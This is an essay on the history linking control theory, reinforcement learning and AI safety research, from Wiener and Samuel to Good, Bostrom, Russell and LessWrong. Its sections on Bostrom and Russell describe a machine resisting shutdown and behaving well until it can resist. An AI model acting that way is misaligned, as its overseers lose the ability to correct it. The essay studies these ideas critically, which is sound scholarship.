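In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) explained to control engineers how reinforcement learning relates to their field. They presented the paper at the American Control Conference in Boston, and an engineering magazine printed it the following year. The title defines reinforcement learning in engineers' terms. *Optimal* control seeks the best performance by a chosen measure. *Adaptive* control handles a plant (the system being controlled) whose behaviour is not fully known. An adaptive method is *indirect* if it first estimates a model of the plant and then designs a controller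 from the model, and *direct* if it improves the controller without one. Nearly all existing methods for adaptive optimal control were indirect. The paper offered Q-learning as a direct method that needs far less computation at each step.

The two vocabularies match closely:

| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning | In the worked problem |
|---|---|---|
| plant | environment | whatever turns x and u into x + u |
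| controller | policy | u = −0.618x |
| control input | action | u |
| cost | reward, with the sign reversed | x² + u² |
| lowest remaining cost | value | 1.618x² |
| system identification | learning a model | finding out that the next error is x + u |

A reinforcement learner can solve the worked problem without being given the rule that the next error is x + u. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each trial, it computes a new estimate by adding the cost just observed to the lowest Q available in the state that followed, then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. This update is itself a feedback loop, and Sutton and colleagues call the fraction a gain.

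Suppose that the learner stores Q as a sum of multiples of x², xu and u², so that it has three numbers to find. It makes three trials from an error of 1. Doing nothing costs 1 and leaves the error at 1. An action of +1 costs 2 and leaves an error of 2, and an action of −1 costs 2 and leaves no error. To keep the arithmetic short, let the learner recalculate all three numbers from these trials in every round, instead of moving part of the way:

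| Round | Estimate of Q | Best action according to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² + u² | u = 0 |
| 2 | 2x² + 2xu + 2u² | u = −0.5x |
| 3 | 2.5x² + 3xu + 2.5u² | u = −0.6x |
| 4 | 2.6x² + 3.2xu + 2.6u² | u = −0.615x |

In the first round the learner counts only the immediate cost, so doing nothing looks best. Each further round adds one more step of consequences, and the rule approaches the engineer's answer, −0.618x.

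The learner still lacks an equation for the plant. An engineer who knew the costs, and knew that the plant was linear, could have found the equation x + u from the first two trials and worked out everything else on paper, including the fact that any gain above 2 would make the error grow. The learner may discover that limit only by trying a large gain on the real plant. It also can't easily adjust to new aims. If the cost of effort tripled, the engineer would solve P² = P + 3 and change the rule to −0.434x at once. The learner would have to learn its three numbers again, because they combine the plant's behaviour with the old costs.

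Sutton and colleagues conceded that for simple linear problems like this one, it makes little practical difference whether a method is direct. Direct methods have an advantage when designing a controller from a model takes a great deal of computation. Watkins had proved that Q-learning finds the best policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, but his proof assumes a finite table of states and actions. Bradtke noted soon afterwards that the few convergence results then available all applied to systems with finitely many states, so they did not cover the worked problem, where x can be any number.

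A learner can also build a model as it goes. In 1990 Sutton described Dyna, a family of programs that learn how their environment responds, then practise on the learned model as well as in reality. This recovers part of what a direct method gives up by learning without a model. Researchers argued through the 1990s over whether it was better to learn with or without a model, and Sutton told Communications of the ACM that he and his colleagues settled on running both at once.

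### Backgammon, lifts and large problems

Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program showed that learning from samples could work on a problem too large for Bellman's method, dynamic programming. Backgammon, as Tesauro represented it, has about 10²⁰ states. Barto and his colleagues estimated that the fastest computers of the day would need more than 1,000 years to go through them once, and dynamic programming requires several passes. Tesauro's program played more than a million games against itself and came to play nearly as well as the strongest humans. It succeeded because it concentrated its computation on positions that come up in play.

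Barto's student Robert Crites then worked on an engineering problem, dispatching four lifts in a ten-storey building. His controllers learned from 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days on a workstation, and in simulation they beat the best conventional rules the group knew of. Crites could simulate the building, but neither he nor Barto could write down the probabilities that dynamic programming requires. Learning controllers without those probabilities was a real advance for control engineers, although nobody tested the controllers in an actual building.

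### Backpropagation and the return of neural networks

Tesauro's program stored its knowledge in a neural network with more than one layer, a kind that nobody in AI could train well when *Perceptrons* appeared. Tesauro trained the network with backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. Williams also co-wrote the paper on direct adaptive optimal control.

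Control engineers had used the same calculation since about 1960, when Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson applied it to the flight paths of aircraft and rockets. The worked problem shows how it goes if it stops after two corrections, with a last charge for the square of the final error. Start with an error of 10 and a plan to do nothing, so that the error stays at 10 throughout. Then work backwards:

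1. A small increase in the final error raises the cost by 20 times as much, because the slope of x² at 10 is 20.
2. A small increase in the middle error has the same direct effect, and it also raises the final error, so its total effect is 40.
3. The second correction changes only the final error, so the slope of the total cost with respect to it is 20. For the first correction the slope is 40.

Both corrections should therefore become negative, and the first should change more. An engineer who repeats the calculation, adjusting the corrections slightly each time, will arrive at −6 and −2. The numbers 20 and 40 are the costates in Pontryagin's principle. In a neural network, layers replace the time steps and connection weights replace the corrections, but the backward pass is the same.

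Control engineers had backpropagation first, as a method in optimal control, but this does not show that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams learned it from them. The calculation is an application of the chain rule, and scientists have often found it independently. Varshney cites papers from 1990 and 1993 that connected backpropagation with control theory, but backpropagation was already well known by then.

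Neural networks were back in use long before they returned to the main AI conferences. Varshney counted the papers with "neural" in the title at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. There were none in 2013, 7 in 2015, 30 in 2016 and 92 in 2018. By then the networks had greatly improved the accuracy of image and speech recognition, and companies and journalists were already calling them AI. Varshney concludes that hype drove their acceptance, because it would otherwise have come sooner. He had trained as an electrical engineer and became an AI researcher at the end of 2017, when IBM reorganised its laboratories, but his work stayed the same.

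### Control theory and language models

Nosrati and colleagues sort recent research linking control theory and large language models into three kinds. In the first, engineers use language models to help design controllers and run studies. In the second, researchers apply ideas from control to the models, for example by treating a prompt as an input that steers the output, or by adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. In the third, researchers analyse the model itself as a dynamical system and ask the questions Kalman asked, such as which states an input can reach. Some designers have also built state-space equations into the model, as in the Mamba architecture.

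Nosrati and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, as a control loop. Developers first train a model on text and collect people's judgements of its answers. They then train a second model to predict those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. In this comparison, the language model is the plant, the human feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller.

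The comparison is useful, but during the last stage the sensor measures a predicted score, and the algorithm responds to that. People's actual opinions enter only when developers collect more of them. If the prediction is wrong, the loop will hold the model to the wrong target. Sutton also counts this kind of training as a use of reinforcement learning's tools, though he doubts that language models have goals of their own.

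The survey's history section suggests that the split is now largely forgotten. Nosrati and colleagues write that cybernetics and AI had become "closely intertwined" by the 1960s, the decade in which Newell thought the two fields separated. Their examples are robots, such as the Stanford Cart and Minsky's mechanical arm. Robots did keep some feedback inside AI laboratories, but the survey does not mention that their builders had stopped attending the control engineers' conferences. It describes current work on control and language models as fragmented and lacking a unified framework.

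The statisticians Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, see a similar revival of Wiener's ideas in research on predictions that change what they predict. A forecast that a road will be empty, for instance, can send drivers onto it. Researchers now ask whether a program that repeatedly retrains on the results of its own forecasts will settle down, which is the old question of stability.

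### How complete was the barrier?

Between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, AI and control theory were almost completely separate as institutions, and an AI student would not ordinarily encounter Bellman's work. The separation was much weaker for individual researchers. Michie worked on pole-balancing in the 1960s, Klopf read both literatures, and Paul Werbos wrote about the links between dynamic programming and learning in 1977. They had few colleagues in this work, and it spread slowly.

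The best measure of the harm done by the split is the 30 years between Samuel's paper and Watkins's. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the computers of 1960 could not have played a million games of backgammon. But 1960s computers could have run Q-learning on a small table of states, and the mathematics was available, so a conversation between Samuel and Bellman might have shortened the gap by a decade or two.

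Only part of control theory returned to AI. Sutton and colleagues divided control problems into tracking, where the main issue is stability, and optimal control, where the main issue is finding the best action, and then connected reinforcement learning to optimal control. Bellman's equation is now basic to reinforcement learning. The theorem that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy doesn't limit how badly the system may behave while it learns. Stability theory, the older half of control theory, stayed largely with engineers. A recent textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), lists linear algebra, probability and optimisation as its main prerequisites, and includes feedback control among the subjects that would "enhance your appreciation".

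## Where did AI safety research come from?

Writers on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, often begin with a sentence from a warning that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published in the journal *Science* on 6 May 1960. Four months later *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop. The exchange looks like evidence that the split deprived AI researchers of an early understanding of safety, although later writers mostly took up the half of Wiener's argument about purposes rather than the half about feedback.

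### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Those who believed this often assumed that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but objected that they might not understand it in time to intervene.

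He gave the example of a driver who hits a wall before he can react. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the driver takes a second to react, the car travels another 20 metres before he brakes. He will therefore hit a wall that he first sees from 50 metres away, even though the brakes alone could have stopped the car in that distance.

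Wiener drew the same lesson from medicine, as he had with purpose tremor in the 1940s. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position. "Human action is a feedback action," Wiener wrote. Similarly, someone who can switch a machine off still needs to know when to do it.

Wiener thought that the designers of draughts programs that learned, like Samuel's, no longer understood many of the steps by which the programs reached their conclusions. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

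His most modest example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The same wrong goal does more damage the longer he takes to notice it. If the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, he has 7,000 surplus bottles after a week and about 180,000 after six months.

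Wiener's famous warning applies to machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is over. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A badly chosen purpose matters less when people can correct the machine early, so designers can choose the purpose more carefully or improve the feedback.

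Other parts of the article are weaker. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whom their owners want to be both clever and obedient, and argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A slave disobeys because he has interests of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. He also assumed that a person would correct the machine. A control engineer could fit the bottle factory with a device, as fast as the factory itself, that halts production when the warehouse is full. But the device would protect the owner only against problems the engineer had foreseen.

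### Samuel's refutation

Samuel was well placed to reply, since his own draughts program was the kind of machine Wiener had used as evidence. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

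This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. If a machine's intentions all derive from its programmer's, it has no interests of its own to rebel for. But it does not answer the argument about the bottle factory, which also has no will and keeps making bottles because someone set it to do so. The danger lies in what Samuel calls subsidiary intentions, because a programmer may specify a goal and rules without foreseeing what follows from them.

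The claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true if it means that the inputs determine the output, but false if it means that whoever supplies the inputs already knows the output. Euclid's axioms determine every theorem that follows from them, but a person can write down the axioms without knowing the theorems. Similarly, Samuel's program and its practice games determined its final weights, but the program had to learn them because he could not have written them down beforehand.

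Samuel's description also fits recent AI systems less well than the programs of 1960. Engineers write the training procedure for a large neural network, but not the rules that the trained network follows. Wiener has turned out to be more accurate than Samuel about whether programmers would know what they had put into their machines. Buchanan and colleagues also consider the past decade's progress closer to Wiener's programme of the 1940s than to the one McCarthy and his colleagues proposed for Dartmouth.

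IBM had a commercial interest in reassuring the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows newspaper coverage of Wiener's warning, including a report that IBM's experts saw no threat from electronic brains. But Samuel seems to have meant what he said, because he kept saying it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears "largely unjustified".

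Samuel was commenting there on a calmer article from 1952, in which Wiener denied that machines had an independent will and said the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel presented the 1960 article as a change of mind, but the bottle factory is such an embodiment, so Wiener's view on this point had changed less than Samuel thought. The good record of computers up to 1981 was also weak evidence against Wiener, because people could still interrupt almost any computer of that time before it did irreversible harm.

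The exchange should not be read as a general disagreement between cyberneticians and AI researchers, because Samuel's program used feedback and Minsky shared some of Wiener's concern about machines whose values might drift. The worry was also older than Wiener's article. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled.

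### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, a year before Wiener delivered the lecture that became his article. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur. It might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

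Good therefore had his own version of the argument about purpose before Wiener's article appeared. He also guessed that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was close to the critical size, so the world might go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

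Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus hoped that the machine would solve the problem of control, but this is a poor plan if people are unsure whether it will be docile.

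Good's 1965 paper has 108 numbered references and a few extra ones, none of them to Wiener. He cited only three earlier pieces for the intelligence explosion, all his own, the first from 1951. He knew Wiener, who had once told him that McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons drew on Wiener's unpublished work. He also cited the cyberneticians Ashby, MacKay, Pask, Uttley and Grey Walter, as well as Samuel and Minsky. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network that people would educate by positive and negative reinforcement. He took ideas about brains and learning from cybernetics, but not Wiener's warning or the theory of stability.

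Good could have used that theory to ask how the size of the improvements would change from one machine to the next. A machine that designs a better machine is part of a positive feedback loop, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. If each machine is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the improvements instead start at 10% and halve each time, no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original. Good's argument shows that the loop exists, but not that it explodes, because he did not estimate how the improvements would change.

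### What Bostrom and Russell took

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made Good's argument widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also wrote its feedback loop as an equation, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the machine further. As the machine supplies more of the effort, improvement may speed up. This is simple feedback mathematics, but it describes growth and does not depend on Wiener's work.

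Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory. This does not prove that he borrowed the idea, and the two men gave different reasons why people might fail to stop such a machine. Wiener's factory owner finds out too late. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist. Control engineers do not normally expect the system they are controlling to hide its state from them, so the standard theory of stability would not have resolved Bostrom's main worry.

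Wiener more clearly influenced Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Russell and Andrew Critch credit Wiener with tracing the risk to the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose, and Good with adding the threat of rapid self-improvement. They do not mention the claim that people may be unable to correct the machine in time.

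Other writers on alignment treat the 1960 sentence in much the same way. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes it beside Russell's warning about machines with objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Its quotation has an ellipsis in place of the words about speed, irrevocability and missing data, which explain why people cannot interfere. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quotes the whole sentence but concludes from it only that a machine's objectives should match its users' real goals.

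Russell's proposed remedy also restores human correction. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn those preferences from people's behaviour. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) take this as the typical standard of good design in AI safety, where the designer represents every human concern as something uncertain that the system can learn.

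Uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. Suppose the machine calculates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, on average. If the machine first lets the owner veto the action, the owner will block it in the bad cases, and the average rises to 6. A machine that aims to benefit its owner therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

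The calculation assumes that the owner can recognise a bad action and stop it in time. If the veto comes too late in half of the bad cases, the average falls to 4. If it always comes too late, the average is 2 again, and the switch is worthless. Russell's remedy is therefore limited by Wiener's point that people may be unable to intervene in time, which is usually left out of the quotation. Russell took the quotation and the argument about purpose from Wiener, but his mathematics came from probability and decision theory.

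### Forums, philosophers and funders

None of these writers founded a research field on Wiener's article. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who presented very capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a university degree, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI, though its aim later became making AI safe. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where people discussed the dangers of AI at length, years before most universities took an interest.

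Some of the forum's readers also belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some members concluded that preventing an AI disaster was among the best uses of money. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. AI safety researchers now had funders outside the agencies that had paid for AI and cybernetics in the 1960s, and these funders were willing to support people without conventional academic careers.

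Machine-learning researchers joined the field in larger numbers from the mid-2010s, when Bo and colleagues think it took a more formal shape. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described accidents in terms of reward functions and training data, which other machine-learning researchers could work on directly. Dean and colleagues found in 2021 that AI safety still had no conference of its own. Its researchers met at workshops attached to the main machine-learning and AI conferences, and at laboratories such as OpenAI and Russell's centre.

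Bo and colleagues cite scholars who argue that AI safety's early ties to effective altruism and the rationality forums made the field ideologically uniform and kept outsiders away. The field later broadened to include system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how whole organisations and machines fail. Engineers had been doing that work for decades, so its late inclusion suggests that they had little influence on AI safety at the start.

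### A rival explanation for the gap

If safety researchers know little control theory, it may be because of who founded their field rather than what happened in 1956. Yudkowsky taught himself, Bostrom was trained mainly as a philosopher, and many of the people who followed them came from mathematics or computer science. Dean and colleagues also note that the branch of AI behind AI safety borrowed heavily from economics, especially mechanism design, which starts with a desired outcome and designs incentives that lead people to it. People with this training would naturally ask what goals a machine should have and what it has reason to do, but would be less likely to ask control theory questions, such as how late its measurements arrive.

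A few biographies cover only some of the field's early members, and surveys of current researchers don't fill the gap well. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied the interaction of technology and society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical questions. These are research areas rather than degrees, and the respondents had spent an average of only 4.4 years in the field, so most had arrived long after its founders. About 71% worked in universities, so the large AI companies are probably underrepresented. The survey suggests that researchers keep habits from their training, since the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did.

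A neighbouring field provides better support for the rival explanation. Dean and colleagues compare AI safety with what they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, the study of robots, power grids and other automatic systems that have to work around people. This field came out of robotics and human-factors engineering, and its researchers use classical control theory. Like aerospace engineers, they tend to prove that a system is safe and add backup equipment in case the proof misses something. For example, they may calculate which states a system can reach, treating people's unpredictable behaviour as a disturbance, and then keep the system out of any state in which a collision is unavoidable, as it is for Wiener's driver once he is within 60 metres of the wall.

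So engineers kept the feedback half of Wiener's argument, but AI safety's founders had little reason to read those engineers' work. Dean and colleagues call their identification of this third field somewhat speculative, and it is only one case. Still, it shows that a community working on safe autonomous systems could keep control theory when its founders already knew it.

The two explanations are not fully independent. Philosophers would probably not have studied control theory even if AI and cybernetics had remained one subject, so the split can explain little about Bostrom. It may explain more about the machine-learning researchers who joined after 2015, because most of them came from computer science departments, and control theory had become part of electrical engineering. Yudkowsky falls somewhere between, since he taught himself AI from books whose contents AI researchers had chosen.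 Russell fits neither explanation well, because the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig includes a short section on control theory and cybernetics.

If safety researchers know little control theory because of the founders' backgrounds, they should know less of it than other AI researchers with similar degrees. If the split is the cause, both groups should know about equally little.

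## How well do AI safety researchers know the control literature?

A few people who write about AI safety have studied control theory at graduate level, and some have written introductions to it. It is much less clear how typical they are. When critics say that safety researchers are unfamiliar with control, they could mean that the researchers never learned it, that they use it without citing it, or that they looked at it and found little use for it. Lists of courses or references only partly show which of these is true.

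### What computer science students have to learn

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society of computer scientists, published Curriculum 68, its first full guidelines for degree programmes, in March 1968, three years after Newell's date for the split between AI and cybernetics. Curriculum 68 (reprinted in ACM, 1981) describes 22 courses on subjects such as data structures and programming languages, but none on control. It lists "communication and control theory", the two subjects Wiener had joined, under the physical and engineering sciences, as a related area outside computer science.

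The committee's suggestions for master's students kept AI and control even further apart. Of the six possible concentrations it sketched, only theoretical computer science included AI, alongside mathematical logic, and only instrumentation included control theory, alongside the control of industrial processes.

The AI course, an elective, still included a little cybernetics. One of its three topics was the "purposeful behavior of living organisms or artifacts", the subject of a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. But the committee thought some psychology would be useful preparation for the course and did not mention control theory. Newell remembered AI researchers also choosing psychology over control theory.

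The closest course to control was an elective on analog and hybrid computing, which covered differential equations and problems of stability. Few universities taught it. In *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education*, Hemmendinger describes a 1971 survey of 26 institutions that offered doctorates in computer science. Between 22 and 25 of them taught each of the eight required courses or something similar, but hybrid computing was among the least commonly offered advanced courses. ACM left it out of the 1978 guidelines.

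The current guidelines come from ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, separate what every graduate must know from what they recommend for studying an area in depth. They call everything else "non-core", which according to ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) is a new name for electives. AI gets 12 of the 270 required hours. Within the AI part, the topics closest to control have this status:

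| Topic | Status |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, as one type of machine learning | required |
| Human oversight of AI, together with regulation | required |
| An overview of reinforcement learning methods | recommended for study in depth |
| Value iteration and policy iteration, which are forms of Bellman's dynamic programming | elective |
| Robot navigation and control | elective |

Every student should therefore hear that people ought to oversee AI systems, but can skip the mathematics of correcting a system that has gone off course. The mathematics requirements for AI include linear algebra and probability, but list calculus only as "desirable" and omit differential equations. A student who met only these requirements could check the arithmetic of a simple regulator but could not read far into a control textbook. Some students may learn about control elsewhere, since other parts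 of the guidelines cover robots and embedded computers.

The guidelines show that a computer scientist can easily miss control theory, and that this has been true since 1968, but they do not show that AI researchers are ignorant of it. Seven of the twelve AI units have no required hours, including natural language processing, yet safety researchers know about language models. People learn most of a specialism after their first degree, and many safety researchers took that degree in a subject other than computer science. Hemmendinger also doubts that the later guidelines influenced teaching as much as the 1968 ones did.

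The safety texts that newcomers read probably matter more. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has a chapter on safety engineering that includes negative feedback among its principles of safe design. A student who read it would know that engineers have studied accidents for decades. But safety engineering, though it overlaps with control theory, is a different subject, and a student can learn its principles without learning how to tell whether a feedback loop is stable.

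### What a co-authorship study measured

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives the best-known figure on how isolated AI safety researchers are. The figure measures how separate safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study issues such as bias and accountability in systems already in use, and does not cover control theory.

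Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 216 keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors.

Oddly, this is higher than the figure for either group alone. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 1,000 links,

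- 469 join two safety authors,
- 362 join two ethics authors, and
- 169 join a safety author to an ethics author.

The 169 links between the two groups count against each group in its separate figure, but only once in the total. If authors in this network had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed within a group. The actual share was 83.1%, which shows a real separation.

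The 83.1% figure may still exaggerate the divide. More than half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields. The percentages fit a network of only two groups, so the calculation seems either to have left these authors out or to have assigned each of them to one group. If it left them out, the figure covers only the authors least likely to cross over.

None of the 12 conferences was a control engineers' meeting, so the data would leave out a paper that a safety researcher and a control engineer published together at the Conference on Decision and Control. If they published it at a machine-learning conference, both would probably count as safety authors. The method could be extended to control by adding the engineers' conferences and a third group of keywords, but it would still miss a good deal. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because a citation is a noisy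 sign of what its author took from the work. But co-authorship is the wrong measure for a literature this old, because researchers can still read Wiener and Bellman but can no longer write papers with them.

### Why reference lists mislead

Counting citations is the obvious alternative, but a simple count could understate or overstate how well researchers know the control literature. It would miss I. J. Good, who knew Wiener but did not cite him in 1965. It would also include alignment writers who quote Wiener's sentence about purpose but don't discuss what he said about feedback.

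Citations of work on reinforcement learning are also hard to classify. A safety researcher who uses Bellman's equation will often cite a reinforcement learning textbook, because most people in AI learn the equation from one. This may or may not count as citing control theory, depending on the study's counting rule. A sensible study would report two numbers, one for citations of works by control engineers and cyberneticians and another for citations of reinforcement learning works that use their mathematics.

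Searching for the word "control" doesn't help to find AI safety papers that draw on control theory. Roytburg and Miller list "AI Control", which means research on constraining a model's harmful behaviour, among the main branches of AI safety. Papers on it use the word many times and may have nothing to do with control theory. "Feedback" is an even worse search term, because it also matches papers that mention reinforcement learning from human feedback.

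It would be better to start from problems that both fields study. Roytburg and Miller recall the five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out in 2016: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. The last two have close counterparts in control. Safe exploration means keeping a system out of dangerous states while it learns, a concern control engineers share about adaptive controllers. Distributional shift means that a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained for, much as a controller may have to run a plant that differs from its designer's model. If papers on these two problems rarely cite the control engineers who worked on them, that would suggest that safety researchers don't know the control literature well, whereas a paper on, say, how to phrase a survey about AI would have no reason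 to cite it.

### Control theory on LessWrong

The LessWrong forum had published two introductions to control theory by the mid-2010s. The first was by someone who had used simple feedback loops to keep a simulated walking robot on its feet in a wind it could not sense. The post challenged a view popular on the forum, that successful action depends on reasoning with probabilities as Bayes's theorem prescribes. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without reasoning or a model of the weather.

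The post also described an experiment that anyone can run on a computer. A person uses a mouse to hold a moving mark on a target, while the program adds a slowly drifting disturbance to the mouse's position. The mouse's position has a correlation of about −0.99 with the disturbance, which the person cannot see, and almost none with the mark, which the person is watching. This is because the hand cancels nearly all of the disturbance, so the mark hardly moves. A psychologist who looked only for a link between what the person sees and does would miss the feedback loop.

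The readers who replied varied in how well they knew control theory. One, who had specialised in it at graduate school, objected that control engineers use Bayesian inference all the time, in the Kalman filter. Another pointed out that the post had omitted a method chemical engineers often use, which is to measure a disturbance before it reaches the process and correct for it in advance. A third, who said they had not studied control theory, gave the page numbers of a relevant example in a textbook on optimal control.

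The second introduction was a series of three posts by someone who had taken about two years of graduate classes in control. It covered stability, the danger of delay, and the steady error that a simple controller can leave. Suppose the sun warms a house by 1 degree an hour, and an air conditioner cools it by 1 degree an hour for every degree above the target. At the target temperature the air conditioner does nothing, so the house warms up. It settles 1 degree too warm, where the cooling balances the sun. Engineers usually remove this error by making the controller also respond to the error accumulated over time.

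This writer knew the subject and doubted that it would help much with AI. Proving results about utility functions, which score outcomes by desirability, looked like a far easier way to make a machine preserve human values. But the writer thought controllers might behave less drastically than machines that maximise something. An acquaintance had imagined an AI in charge of street lighting that destroyed the sun to stop the streets from being too bright, whereas a controller might buy some umbrellas, because its effort is proportional to the error.

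Both introductions were mainly about people and drew on the engineer William Powers, who explained human behaviour as a hierarchy of feedback loops. The longer one left out controller design, which takes up most of engineers' effort. The forum's reference pages covered even less. LessWrong Wiki's *Control theory* defines a control system as a device that keeps a variable at a certain value using only the variable's current value. This definition fits a thermostat, but not a controller that uses a Kalman filter to forecast the state of the system it controls. Someone who relied on it would have understood feedback but missed most of what control engineers have done since 1960.

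### Safety researchers who use control, and some who doubt it

More recently, *Maintaining Alignment During RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (Millidge, 2025) proposed treating the alignment of self-improving systems as a problem for control theory. On LessWrong, one reader replied that control theory "doesn't seem to provide a lot of insight here", since nobody knows the equivalent of physics for self-improvement. Another thought the proposals were reasonable but standard for the forum. Both readers seem to have already known about feedback control.

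Other safety researchers have worked on the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics. In 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. Engineers use much the same method to calculate which states an aircraft or a robot can reach. In both cases, the proof may not hold in the real world if the model is inaccurate.

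These examples show that some AI safety researchers have encountered control theory. They don't show how common such knowledge is, because they come from people who write about control, who are the most likely to know it.

### How to find out

Someone who never learned control theory, someone who uses it without citing it and someone who has rejected it may all have the same reference list. They would answer a survey differently:

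| Researcher | A problem about stability | References to control works | Opinion of its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| has not learned control theory | usually wrong | few or none | none, or a guess |
| uses it without citing it | usually right | few or none | favourable |
| has judged it unhelpful | usually right | few or none | unfavourable, with reasons |

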